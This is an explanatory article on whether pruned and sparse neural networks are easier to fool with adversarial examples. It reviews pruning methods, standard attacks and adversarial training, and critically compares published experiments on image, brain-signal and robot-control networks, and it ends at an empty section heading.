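# Adversarial Vulnerability of Pruned and Sparse Neural Networks

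## Sparse networks, adversarial examples and how the two are compared

Pruning removes weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network, to make the network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. An engineer fitting an image classifier onto a phone or security camera can often delete most of its weights, train the rest a little longer, and get almost the same accuracy on test images as before. According to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), even heavy pruning barely reduces top-1 accuracy, the share of inputs for which the network's top prediction is correct.

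An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. A network can score well on ordinary images and still fail on nearly all of these, so test accuracy doesn't show whether a pruned classifier is easier to fool than the dense network it came from, which has all its weights in place. For years few people checked. Gui and colleagues noted in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that researchers judged most compression methods only by accuracy on unmodified test images. Many have checked since, and they disagree. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) describes the research as equivocal. The disagreement is partly about the networks themselves and partly a result of pruning, attacking and comparing them in different ways.

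### Weights, masks and sparsity

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, write the pruning problem as follows. A network has p weights, collected in a vector θ. The engineer picks a sparsity s, the fraction of weights that will be exactly zero, which leaves k = p(1 − s) weights, rounded down. A mask m is a list of p zeros and ones with at most k ones, and the pruned network computes with θ ⊙ m, the entry-by-entry product. If four weights are 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.01 and the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0, the network now uses 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0, at 50% sparsity. The best mask solves

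min over m of Σᵢ L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ, yᵢ), with at most k ones in m,

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output for training input xᵢ moves away from the correct label yᵢ. Nobody can search all the masks. A toy network of 100 weights with 10 survivors already allows about 17 trillion of them. Practical methods therefore use a rule of thumb, such as deleting the smallest weights, or learn the mask during training.

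The usual approach is to train a dense network, prune it, and then fine-tune it by training the remaining weights further to recover accuracy. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026), a guide to running models on the AI chips in devices, recommends pruning and fine-tuning in rounds, with a small cut each time. Several of the papers that Piras and colleagues surveyed reported little difference between many small cuts and one large one. Other methods prune during training, or look for a sparse subnetwork first and train only that. The engineer can impose the same sparsity on every layer (local pruning) or set only the total sparsity and let it vary between layers (global pruning).

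Sparsity figures need some care because authors report them under several names and define some of those names differently. A network that keeps a tenth of its weights has 90% sparsity, but *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found that some authors would give its compression ratio as 10 and others as 10%. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) found that some authors use "Pruned%" for the share of weights removed and others for the share that remains.

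Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a layer. Because it can target the least useful weights one at a time, it usually reaches high sparsity with little loss of accuracy. However, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) points out that the irregular pattern of remaining weights runs inefficiently on modern hardware and that storing their positions takes extra memory. *SPRUNN* (2026) adds that ordinary chips gain much speed from unstructured pruning only at high sparsity.

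Structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or channels. A filter is a small block of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image to detect one pattern. Removing 32 of a layer's 64 filters leaves an ordinary layer of 32, which any chip can run faster. But accuracy is harder to keep, because a filter that is unimportant on the whole may still contain a few important weights, which are removed with it. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity zeroes two weights in every group of four. According to *SpenseGPT* (2026), hardware from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta supports it, though the pattern fixes sparsity at 50%.

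### How small a change, and what the attacker knows

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example relative to an image x that the network classifies correctly. An altered image z is adversarial if it gets a different label, is still a valid image, and lies within a distance ε of x, called the perturbation budget. The meaning of ε depends on how distance is measured, and the two most common measures are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

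The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every number by up to 8/255, about 0.03. Changing all of them by the full amount produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein used on the same images. That ℓ2 budget, however, would let the attacker change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

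A pruned network can be more robust than its dense counterpart under one norm and less robust under another. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo et al., 2018) compared two downloaded versions of LeNet-300-100, a small digit classifier, one dense and one with 98.21% sparsity. The sparse version scored higher on resistance to ℓ∞ changes (0.3823 against 0.2663) but lower on resistance to ℓ2 changes (1.1058 against 1.3899).

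Attackers also differ in their access to the model. In a white-box attack, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the attacker has the network's architecture and all its weights. A black-box attacker has no such access and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on another network in the hope that they also fool the target. If the target is a pruned model, that other network may well be the dense network it was pruned from, if its owner has published it.

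Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Reports need to name the attack because a better one might have succeeded where it failed. Any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight; FGSM computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, keeps only the sign of each answer, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

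x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single linear unit to explain why such a crude step works. The unit multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if ε stays small. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and ε of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 9.6, although no pixel has changed visibly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

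FGSM is exact for a simple linear classifier and an approximation for anything else, since it trusts the slope at the starting point over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) checks the slope again as it goes. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attack

1. starts from a random point within the budget around the original image;
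2. computes the gradient there and takes a small step of size α in the direction of its sign;
3. projects the result back into the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping any value that has strayed more than ε from the original;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network under attack depended heavily on which attack was used. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Against seven-step PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. A reader who saw 56.1% reported for a pruned network in one paper and 45.8% for a dense network in another could wrongly conclude that pruning had added ten points of robustness.

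DeepFool asks how small a change can be and still alter the label. The method comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. Suppose a classifier has two classes and decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary between the classes is then a flat surface, the nearest point on it lies straight ahead, and the smallest change that reaches it is

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

A real network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool treats it as flat, moves the image to where the flat boundary would lie, and repeats from there until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to every rival class in each round and moves toward the nearest. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to cross the boundary. Averaging the length of these changes over a test set, relative to the length of the images, gives a robustness score that needs no preset limit on their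 size. The procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest change, but on a LeNet digit classifier its average relative change was 0.2, compared with 1.0 for FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about which network is more robust.

A minimum-distance attack also yields robust accuracy at every perturbation budget ε from one run, whereas PGD must be run again for each budget. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against ε for three families of pruned networks and found that the most robust one changed between small and large budgets.

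AutoAttack, the current standard test, is an ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that replace its fixed step size with steps that start large and are halved when progress stalls, after which the attack resumes from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The other uses a loss built from ratios of differences between the network's raw class scores, and tries nine wrong classes in turn as targets. The third attack, FAB, searches for a nearby decision boundary much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

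Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Pruning researchers have been slow to adopt AutoAttack. Of the 26 robustness-aware pruning methods that Piras and colleagues catalogued, nine had been tested with it by their developers, although a few of the rest predate it.

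### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated against the model as it learns. Mądry and colleagues state it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change δ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer one by adjusting the weights to keep the loss low under that change. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on FGSM examples, which cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large budgets, a network trained this way learns to handle FGSM's narrow range of examples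 but has no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Adversarial training also requires a larger network. When they trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same architecture learned the task well from ordinary images. A decision boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. This need for capacity is the best prior reason to expect that pruning will reduce robustness before it reduces accuracy. It isn't conclusive, because a network that was large before pruning may have learned things that a network small from the start could not.

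Gradient masking makes a model look more robust than it is, because the attack follows misleading gradients. Croce and Hein give an example using cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the network's confidence in the right answer approaches 100% and is eventually rounded to zero. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions but leaves PGD without a gradient to follow. One CIFAR-10 defence in their tests kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of their attack and 0.00% against a version whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A pruned network whose scores grew during fine-tuning would appear more robust for the same reason.

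Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients; they broke six of these completely and one partly. They also listed signs of masking. A defence is suspect if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, or if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because the stronger attacker could always have done what the weaker one did. It is also suspect if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed, if a larger budget brings no more successes, or if an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Masking can arise unintentionally, so it could also affect pruning studies. Two early studies, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, found that pruning without adversarial training can help robustness, but both lack an obvious check. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) note in *Relationship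 between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* that neither study gave results for PGD.

### More robust than what?

Even if the attack is sound, researchers must compare a pruned network with a second network to claim that it is more robust, and they have chosen that second network in different ways.

Someone who already has a good dense model would naturally compare the pruned network with that model, to see what is lost by pruning. Jordao and Pedrini made this comparison in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and found that a pruned ResNet56, an image classifier with 56 layers, was more accurate under FGSM than the unpruned original. With stronger attacks, the result can be the opposite. In the benchmark of Piras and colleagues, one adversarially trained network's clean accuracy rose from 81.30% to 83.38% at 90% sparsity, but its accuracy under AutoAttack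 fell from 49.48% to 45.40%.

An engineer with a fixed memory limit must choose between pruning a large network and training a small one. For this choice, the right comparison is with a dense network that has as many weights as the pruned one has nonzero weights. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the two research groups in their review that made this comparison both found the pruned network considerably more robust than a compact network of similar size. They conclude that the apparent effect of pruning depends on whether the two networks have the same capacity. At equal weight counts, a network with unstructured pruning still needs slightly more memory, because it must also store the positions of its nonzero weights.

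Sparse and dense networks in a comparison can differ in training as well as size. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) compares a network at 80% sparsity with a dense one under FGSM and PGD, and finds the sparse network more robust at nearly every attack strength on two image collections. But the dense network had ordinary training, while the sparse one was produced by a procedure designed to improve performance on unfamiliar styles of image. Separating the effect of sparsity from that of the procedure would require a dense network trained with the same procedure. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem whenever the pruned network gets extra rounds of training and the original dense network does not.

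The same attack test should also be interpreted differently depending on whether the networks had ordinary or adversarial training. In an early study by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Pavlitska and colleagues, neither the dense nor the pruned network withstood PGD after ordinary training. When both networks have near-zero accuracy under attack, the test cannot show which is more robust. Differences between ordinarily trained networks appear mostly under weak attacks or small perturbation budgets, where they matter less for defending against a determined attacker.

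Finally, the comparison depends on the choice of score. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. Dividing it by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack. The figures below are invented, for three networks given the same adversarial training and tested against the same attack.

| Network (invented figures) | Nonzero weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
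|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 10 million | 90% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Pruned, 90% sparsity | 1 million | 80% | 46% | 57.5% |
| Small dense network | 1 million | 78% | 40% | 51.3% |

The pruned network's robust accuracy is four points lower than its parent's and six points higher than the small dense network's. Measured by the ratio, it beats its parent too. Barsbey and colleagues use a related measure, the average loss under attack minus the average loss on clean inputs. The nearest equivalent in accuracy is the drop under attack, which also favours the pruned network here, at 34 points compared with 40 for the parent.

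Robust accuracy usually matters most to the camera's owner, because an image that the network gets wrong without an attack is still wrong. The ratio is more useful for judging whether the network's correct decisions have become more fragile, but it can rise even when no decision has become sturdier. Of every 100 images, the parent in the table classifies 40 correctly without an attack but wrongly under one. If pruning only made the network get ten of those 40 wrong without an attack as well, robust accuracy would stay at 50% and the ratio would rise to 62.5%. The extreme case is the tiny digit classifier that put every image in the same class, which has a ratio of 100% because no attack can change its answer.

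## Magnitude pruning and how easily magnitude-pruned networks are fooled

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It is simple enough to use on networks of any size, and it was used in the first test of whether pruning makes a network easier to fool.

Magnitude pruning assumes that the smallest weights affect a network's output least. Each weight multiplies an input and the layer adds up the products, so if the inputs are about equally large, deleting a weight of 0.01 changes the sum much less than deleting one of 0.8. The assumption is only roughly right, because a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input that is nearly always zero. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1990, instead used second derivatives to estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight. But ranking by size takes little computation and scales to large networks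 and datasets, as Zhu and Gupta point out in *To prune, or not to prune* (2017). Both methods judge weights by their effect on ordinary inputs, not on inputs an attacker has altered. Fine-tuning on unmodified images doesn't address attacks either, since it restores clean accuracy but does nothing specific to keep the decision boundary away from those images.

### Train, rank, delete, retrain

The standard procedure comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*:

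1. Train the dense network as usual.
2. Rank the weights by absolute value and set the smallest to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining weights while holding the deleted ones at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network reaches the target sparsity or its accuracy starts to fall.

Han and colleagues set a threshold for each layer, equal to a chosen constant times the standard deviation of that layer's weights, and removed the weights whose magnitude fell below it. If the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero, a threshold of one standard deviation removes about 68% of them, and two standard deviations remove about 95%. Retraining (step 3) starts from the surviving weights' trained values, because networks that restarted from random values recovered less well.

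A network can lose many more weights without becoming less accurate if it is retrained after pruning. AlexNet, an image classifier with 61 million weights, could lose half of them without retraining and stay as accurate. It could lose four fifths with one round of pruning and retraining, and eight ninths with several rounds, which left 6.7 million weights. The retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for training the original network.

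### One-shot and gradual schedules

One-shot pruning makes the whole cut at once and then fine-tunes. Zhu and Gupta's alternative raises sparsity in many small steps while training continues. At training step t, the sparsity is

s_t = s_f + (s_i − s_f) · (1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³,

where s_i is the initial sparsity (usually zero), s_f is the final sparsity, t₀ is the step at which pruning starts, and n is the number of cuts, which come Δt training steps apart. Because of the third power, this is known as the cubic schedule. If the target is 90% sparsity in ten cuts, the first cut removes 24.4% of the weights. Five cuts bring the network to 78.8%, and the tenth removes only 0.09% of the original weights. Zhu and Gupta reasoned that a network has many redundant weights at first and fewer as pruning goes on, so the cuts should shrink.

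The pruning schedule has to fit the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and usually falls during training. If pruning comes too late, the remaining steps are too small to repair the damage. Pruning too early is also a problem because the weights haven't settled, so their sizes are a poor guide to which ones matter. When Zhu and Gupta pruned InceptionV3, an image classifier, to 87.5% sparsity, its accuracy nearly collapsed partway through and then recovered almost as fast. It finished with 74.6% top-1 accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the dense network and 78.0% at 50% sparsity.

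The cubic schedule is still in use. *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025) found that it gave better accuracy than a schedule of equal cuts on a language model with 7 billion weights at 60% sparsity, though with a ranking rule other than plain magnitude. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) combines it with retraining periods that lengthen from 8 to 248 steps as the network gets sparser. Both papers evaluate the schedule by the model's performance on ordinary inputs. Robustness studies have used different schedules, which is one possible reason when their results disagree.

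### Ranking within layers, across layers and by filter

Zhu and Gupta ranked the weights within each layer and gave every pruned layer the same sparsity. Global ranking instead puts all the weights in one list. Suppose one layer has weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and the next has 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At 50% sparsity, layerwise ranking keeps two weights in each layer, while global ranking keeps the whole first layer and deletes the whole second one, which disconnects the network. Global ranking rarely deletes a whole layer at moderate sparsity, and it often preserves accuracy better than layerwise ranking. *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning* (2016) found that global ranking gave better translations at every pruning level than two schemes that ranked weights within groups. When every group lost the same share of its weights, most of the harm came from pruning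 a few groups that were especially important to the model's performance.

*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) applied magnitude pruning to whole filters. Li and colleagues scored each filter by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and deleted the filters with the lowest scores. Deleting a filter also removes its output channel and the part of every filter in the next layer that used this channel, so removing a quarter of a layer's filters cuts computation by a quarter in both layers. On VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, they removed 64% of the weights and 34% of the computation, and the error on CIFAR-10 went from 6.75% to 6.60%. Deleting the smallest filters worked better than deleting random ones or the largest ones. Filters in different layers may have different numbers of weights, so comparing them requires dividing each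 sum by the number of weights in the filter.

### The first test

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, ran what they believed was the first study of how pruning affects resistance to attack. They trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST for ten epochs (passes through the training images), pruned it in one shot with global ranking, and fine-tuned it for ten more. They did this once pruning individual weights and once pruning filters, and each time chose the smallest network that had lost no accuracy. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a 28-layer wide residual network.

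| Ordinary training | Removed | Clean | FGSM, small ε | FGSM, medium ε | FGSM, large ε | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nothing | 99.0% | 70.3% | 30.4% | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | 98% of weights | 99.0% | 47.1% | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 75% of filters | 98.8% | 52.8% | 16.5% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | nothing | 95.2% | 66.1% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% of weights | 94.7% | 54.9% | 33.1% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
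| CIFAR-10 | 60% of filters | 94.5% | 49.9% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 0.0% |

On MNIST, FGSM used budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and PGD took 40 steps with a budget of 0.3. The original CIFAR-10 table lists the same three FGSM budgets, but this looks like a copying error because the text gives a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The table's FGSM figures are safe to compare between networks, but not with results from other papers.

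At the smallest FGSM budget on MNIST, pruning 98% of the weights cut accuracy under attack by 23 points but left clean accuracy unchanged. Wang and colleagues concluded that heavily pruned networks are more vulnerable, and suspected that reduced capacity was the cause. They also judged the weight-pruned and filter-pruned networks more vulnerable to a black-box attack, which trains a substitute network on the target's outputs and transfers adversarial examples from it. The evidence for weight pruning is very thin here. Accuracy under this attack was 59.6% for the dense network, 59.2% for the weight-pruned one and 52.6% for the filter-pruned one.

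### The floor effect

The PGD column does not help settle whether pruning made the networks more fragile, because of a floor effect. The dense MNIST network kept 0.3% accuracy, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images, so no pruned network could score more than 0.3 points lower, even if pruning had moved the decision boundary ten times closer to every image. The gap between the dense and weight-pruned MNIST networks narrows accordingly as the attack gets stronger, from 23.2 to 19.1 to 9.6 points under FGSM, and then to 0.3 under PGD.

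The evidence that ordinarily trained pruned networks are easier to fool therefore comes from FGSM, a one-step attack that can miss adversarial examples. At ε = 0.3, the dense network kept 13.6% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.3% under PGD, so nearly all the images it still classified correctly under FGSM had adversarial examples within the same budget. Part of the FGSM gap between the dense and pruned networks may exist because a single step works better on the pruned network, rather than because the pruned network's decision boundary is closer. PGD might have distinguished these explanations at ε = 0.1, where the gap was largest, but Wang and colleagues reported no PGD results there.

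Measuring the smallest change that fools each network can reveal a difference even when a fixed-budget attack reduces both to 0% accuracy. Suppose the smallest successful changes for three images are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 for the dense network, and 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 for the pruned one. Both networks score 0% at a budget of 0.1, but the pruned network is easier to fool because the average change needed is 0.03, compared with 0.053 for the dense network. At a budget of 0.045, the dense network would classify two of the three images correctly and the pruned network none. However, the averages can hide whether pruning has made all images easier to attack or mainly those that are naturally difficult.

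### Pruning after adversarial training

The second half of Wang and colleagues' paper is more informative about strong attacks because it uses adversarial training, which keeps a network's accuracy under such attacks well above zero. They trained on a mixture of clean images and PGD examples and pruned by the same rules.

| Training with PGD examples | Removed | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nothing | 99.0% | 92.5% |
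| MNIST | 85% of weights | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | 94% of weights | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| MNIST | 40% of filters | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| MNIST | 65% of filters | 98.9% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | nothing | 87.3% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% of weights | 87.5% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% of filters | 87.3% | 47.8% |

On MNIST, filter pruning reduced robustness well before it had much effect on clean accuracy. Removing 65% of the filters lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points and PGD accuracy by 17.1 points. This is stronger evidence than the FGSM gaps, because PGD is a stronger attack and neither network's PGD accuracy was near zero. Weight pruning did much less harm, even when it removed far more of the network.

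On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues could remove 70% of the network's weights or half its filters without reducing its accuracy under PGD. When they removed between 80% and 94% of the weights, PGD accuracy stayed above the dense network's while clean accuracy fell, the reverse of the MNIST result. They suggested that the sparser network used more of its limited capacity for the altered images and less for the clean ones. But they had also blamed lack of capacity for the early loss of robustness on MNIST, so we can't use this explanation to predict which kind of accuracy will fall first.

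Training with FGSM examples was less reliable. The resulting dense CIFAR-10 network had 41.5% accuracy under PGD. Pruning 94% of its weights lowered this to 31.6%, though clean accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.5%. On MNIST, FGSM training gave almost no protection against PGD, with or without pruning.

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) supports the MNIST result for weight pruning. It used a similar network with smaller filters, applied global magnitude pruning and PGD training, and averaged five runs. At ε = 0.3, PGD accuracy was 91.2% for the dense network, 92.3% with 60% of the weights removed and 89.6% with 80% removed. The standard deviation between runs was about one percentage point, so only the drop at 80% may be a real loss, and it is small. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.3% and 98.4%. The paper didn't prune beyond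 80% or report attacks on pruned networks with ordinary training, so the original FGSM finding at 98% pruning remains untested in this setting.

### Small budgets, several norms and nine ways to prune

*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) provides the best evidence for ordinarily trained networks. The researchers tested nine pruning methods on four architectures. They removed individual weights, kernels (the slices of a filter that each read one input channel) or whole filters, chosen by layerwise magnitude, global magnitude or at random. They trained each network until it stopped improving, removed half of its remaining weights and trained it again, repeating this until only one weight in 64 was left. They ran every experiment five times with different random starts.

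They measured robustness in three norms. PGD covered ℓ∞. For ℓ2 they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f is positive until a wrong class has the highest score and zero after that. The attack tries different values of c to balance a small change against a successful one. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, they used the Brendel–Bethge attack. It starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The ℓ2 and ℓ0 attacks both look for the smallest successful change, and Merkle and colleagues read off robust accuracy at four budgets for each norm. They meant the weakest budget to have little effect on the dense network and the strongest to fool it on more than half of the images.

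The table below gives some of their results for ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, on ten classes of photographs. They pruned individual weights by magnitude, ranking them across the whole network. The larger of the two ℓ∞ budgets, 1/255, is an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

| Sparsity | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255 | ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | ℓ0, 70 pixels | ℓ2, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.57% | 55.23% | 34.77% | 47.66% | 47.73% |
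| 50% | 86.21% | 56.88% | 37.73% | 48.44% | 46.41% |
| 75% | 86.58% | 56.25% | 34.69% | 46.17% | 48.20% |
| 87.5% | 86.82% | 52.42% | 25.78% | 38.67% | 47.27% |
| 93.75% | 86.01% | 42.81% | 15.78% | 25.08% | 39.06% |

At 93.75% sparsity, the network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the dense one, but its accuracy under the stronger ℓ∞ attack had dropped by more than half. Neither the floor effect nor the weakness of one-step attacks can explain this drop. The result supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion about heavy pruning with a better test than theirs. It also shows that clean accuracy is a misleading guide to when to stop pruning, since it peaks at 87.5% sparsity, where robust accuracy has already fallen by nine points.

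Merkle and colleagues put more weight on the results at 50% and 75% sparsity, which they call sweet spots because the network is smaller and about as robust as before, or slightly more so. The slight gains are consistent with Guo and colleagues' 2018 finding that moderate sparsity can make a network harder to fool. But for ResNet18, Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images per run, so a gain of one to three percentage points amounts to about three to eight images. The results are therefore only weak evidence that moderate pruning helped, though they are good evidence that it did no great harm here.

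Under the ℓ2 attack, some filter-pruned networks were more robust than the dense one, even at high sparsity. This odd result may be partly a measurement error. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input for ResNet18, changes by 1/255, the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. PGD changes no longer than that left the dense network with 34.77% accuracy. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 10 on the same pixel scale could have used the same changes, yet it left the network with 61.88% accuracy. Either the ℓ2 budgets are on another scale, or the attack missed many adversarial examples. Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because they assumed that gradient masking isn't an issue in pruning, but a gradient-free attack would have been a useful check.

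### Light filter pruning

Jordao and Pedrini's *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* viewed pruning more favourably, but tested much lighter cuts. They typically removed a small share of a network's filters in one round, about 10% for ResNet56, then fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 rose from 21.60% to 25.28%. MobileNetV2, a network for phones, gained 0.64 points, while VGG16 lost 2.21 points even though its clean accuracy rose by 0.89. They also covered the centre of each image with a black square and applied changes such as blur. Pruning often helped on these images, but the changes weren't chosen to exploit the network's weak points, as adversarial perturbations are.

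Their only gradient attack was FGSM, which at 8/255 is a poor measure of robustness for networks trained on clean images. Wang and colleagues' dense CIFAR-10 network, also trained this way, had 0.5% accuracy under PGD. A gain of three or four points under FGSM may therefore be weak evidence of how many images have adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

Another experiment by Jordao and Pedrini suggests that FGSM accuracy is easy to raise slightly. They deleted one filter at a time, without fine-tuning, and counted how often FGSM accuracy rose by any amount. It rose with no change in clean accuracy for 8% of the filters, and for 80% if clean accuracy was allowed to fall by up to one point. Perhaps almost any small disturbance to the weights can make FGSM slightly less effective, whether or not the decision boundary has moved, since it's unlikely that 80% of the filters were each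 making the network substantially easier to fool.

### Brain signals and simulated robots

Two recent studies tested magnitude pruning on networks other than image classifiers. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, pruned networks that decode electrical brain signals to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. They used global ranking, fine-tuning and ordinary training, and attacked with 20-step PGD from five random starts. In EEGNet, a compact decoder, accuracy under PGD was 22.8% for the dense network, 23.1% at 30% sparsity and 23.6% at 50%. In a second decoder, it went from 42.4% to 42.1% at 50% sparsity. Neither dense network was near zero, so a loss from pruning could have shown up, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both.

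At 70% sparsity, EEGNet's clean accuracy fell from 57.4% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give with four classes. Its PGD accuracy was 24.0%, slightly higher than the dense network's. By robust accuracy alone, it would be the best EEGNet in the study, and PGD lowered its accuracy by only two points. Rehman and Shafique rightly treat it as broken rather than robust. The same sparsity can also harm one network much more than another. EEGNet is small and has fewer weights to spare than Wang and colleagues' digit classifier, which lost 98% of its weights without losing accuracy.

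Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, pruned networks that control simulated walking robots, using a cubic schedule. The attacker slightly alters what the robot observes, and robustness is the reward the robot still earns. At their best sparsity, usually between 30% and 70%, pruned networks earned 1.1 to 1.6 times as much reward under attack as a dense network trained to resist such changes. They defined the best sparsity as the one with the highest average of clean and robust scores, so some of this gain may come from choosing the sparsity after seeing the results. In walker2d, a two-legged robot, robustness rose at first and then collapsed beyond 50% sparsity.

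That collapse seems to contradict the title, which refers to a theorem. Pedley and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward an attack can take away. The limit depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, and setting an entry to zero can't make a matrix larger, so pruning can't raise the limit. But the actual loss may be far below the limit before and after pruning, and can rise while the limit falls. Further training can also enlarge the remaining weights. The theorem concerns the difference between reward with and without an attack, which also shrinks when pruning leaves the robot unable to walk.

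### Size compared with other ways of choosing weights

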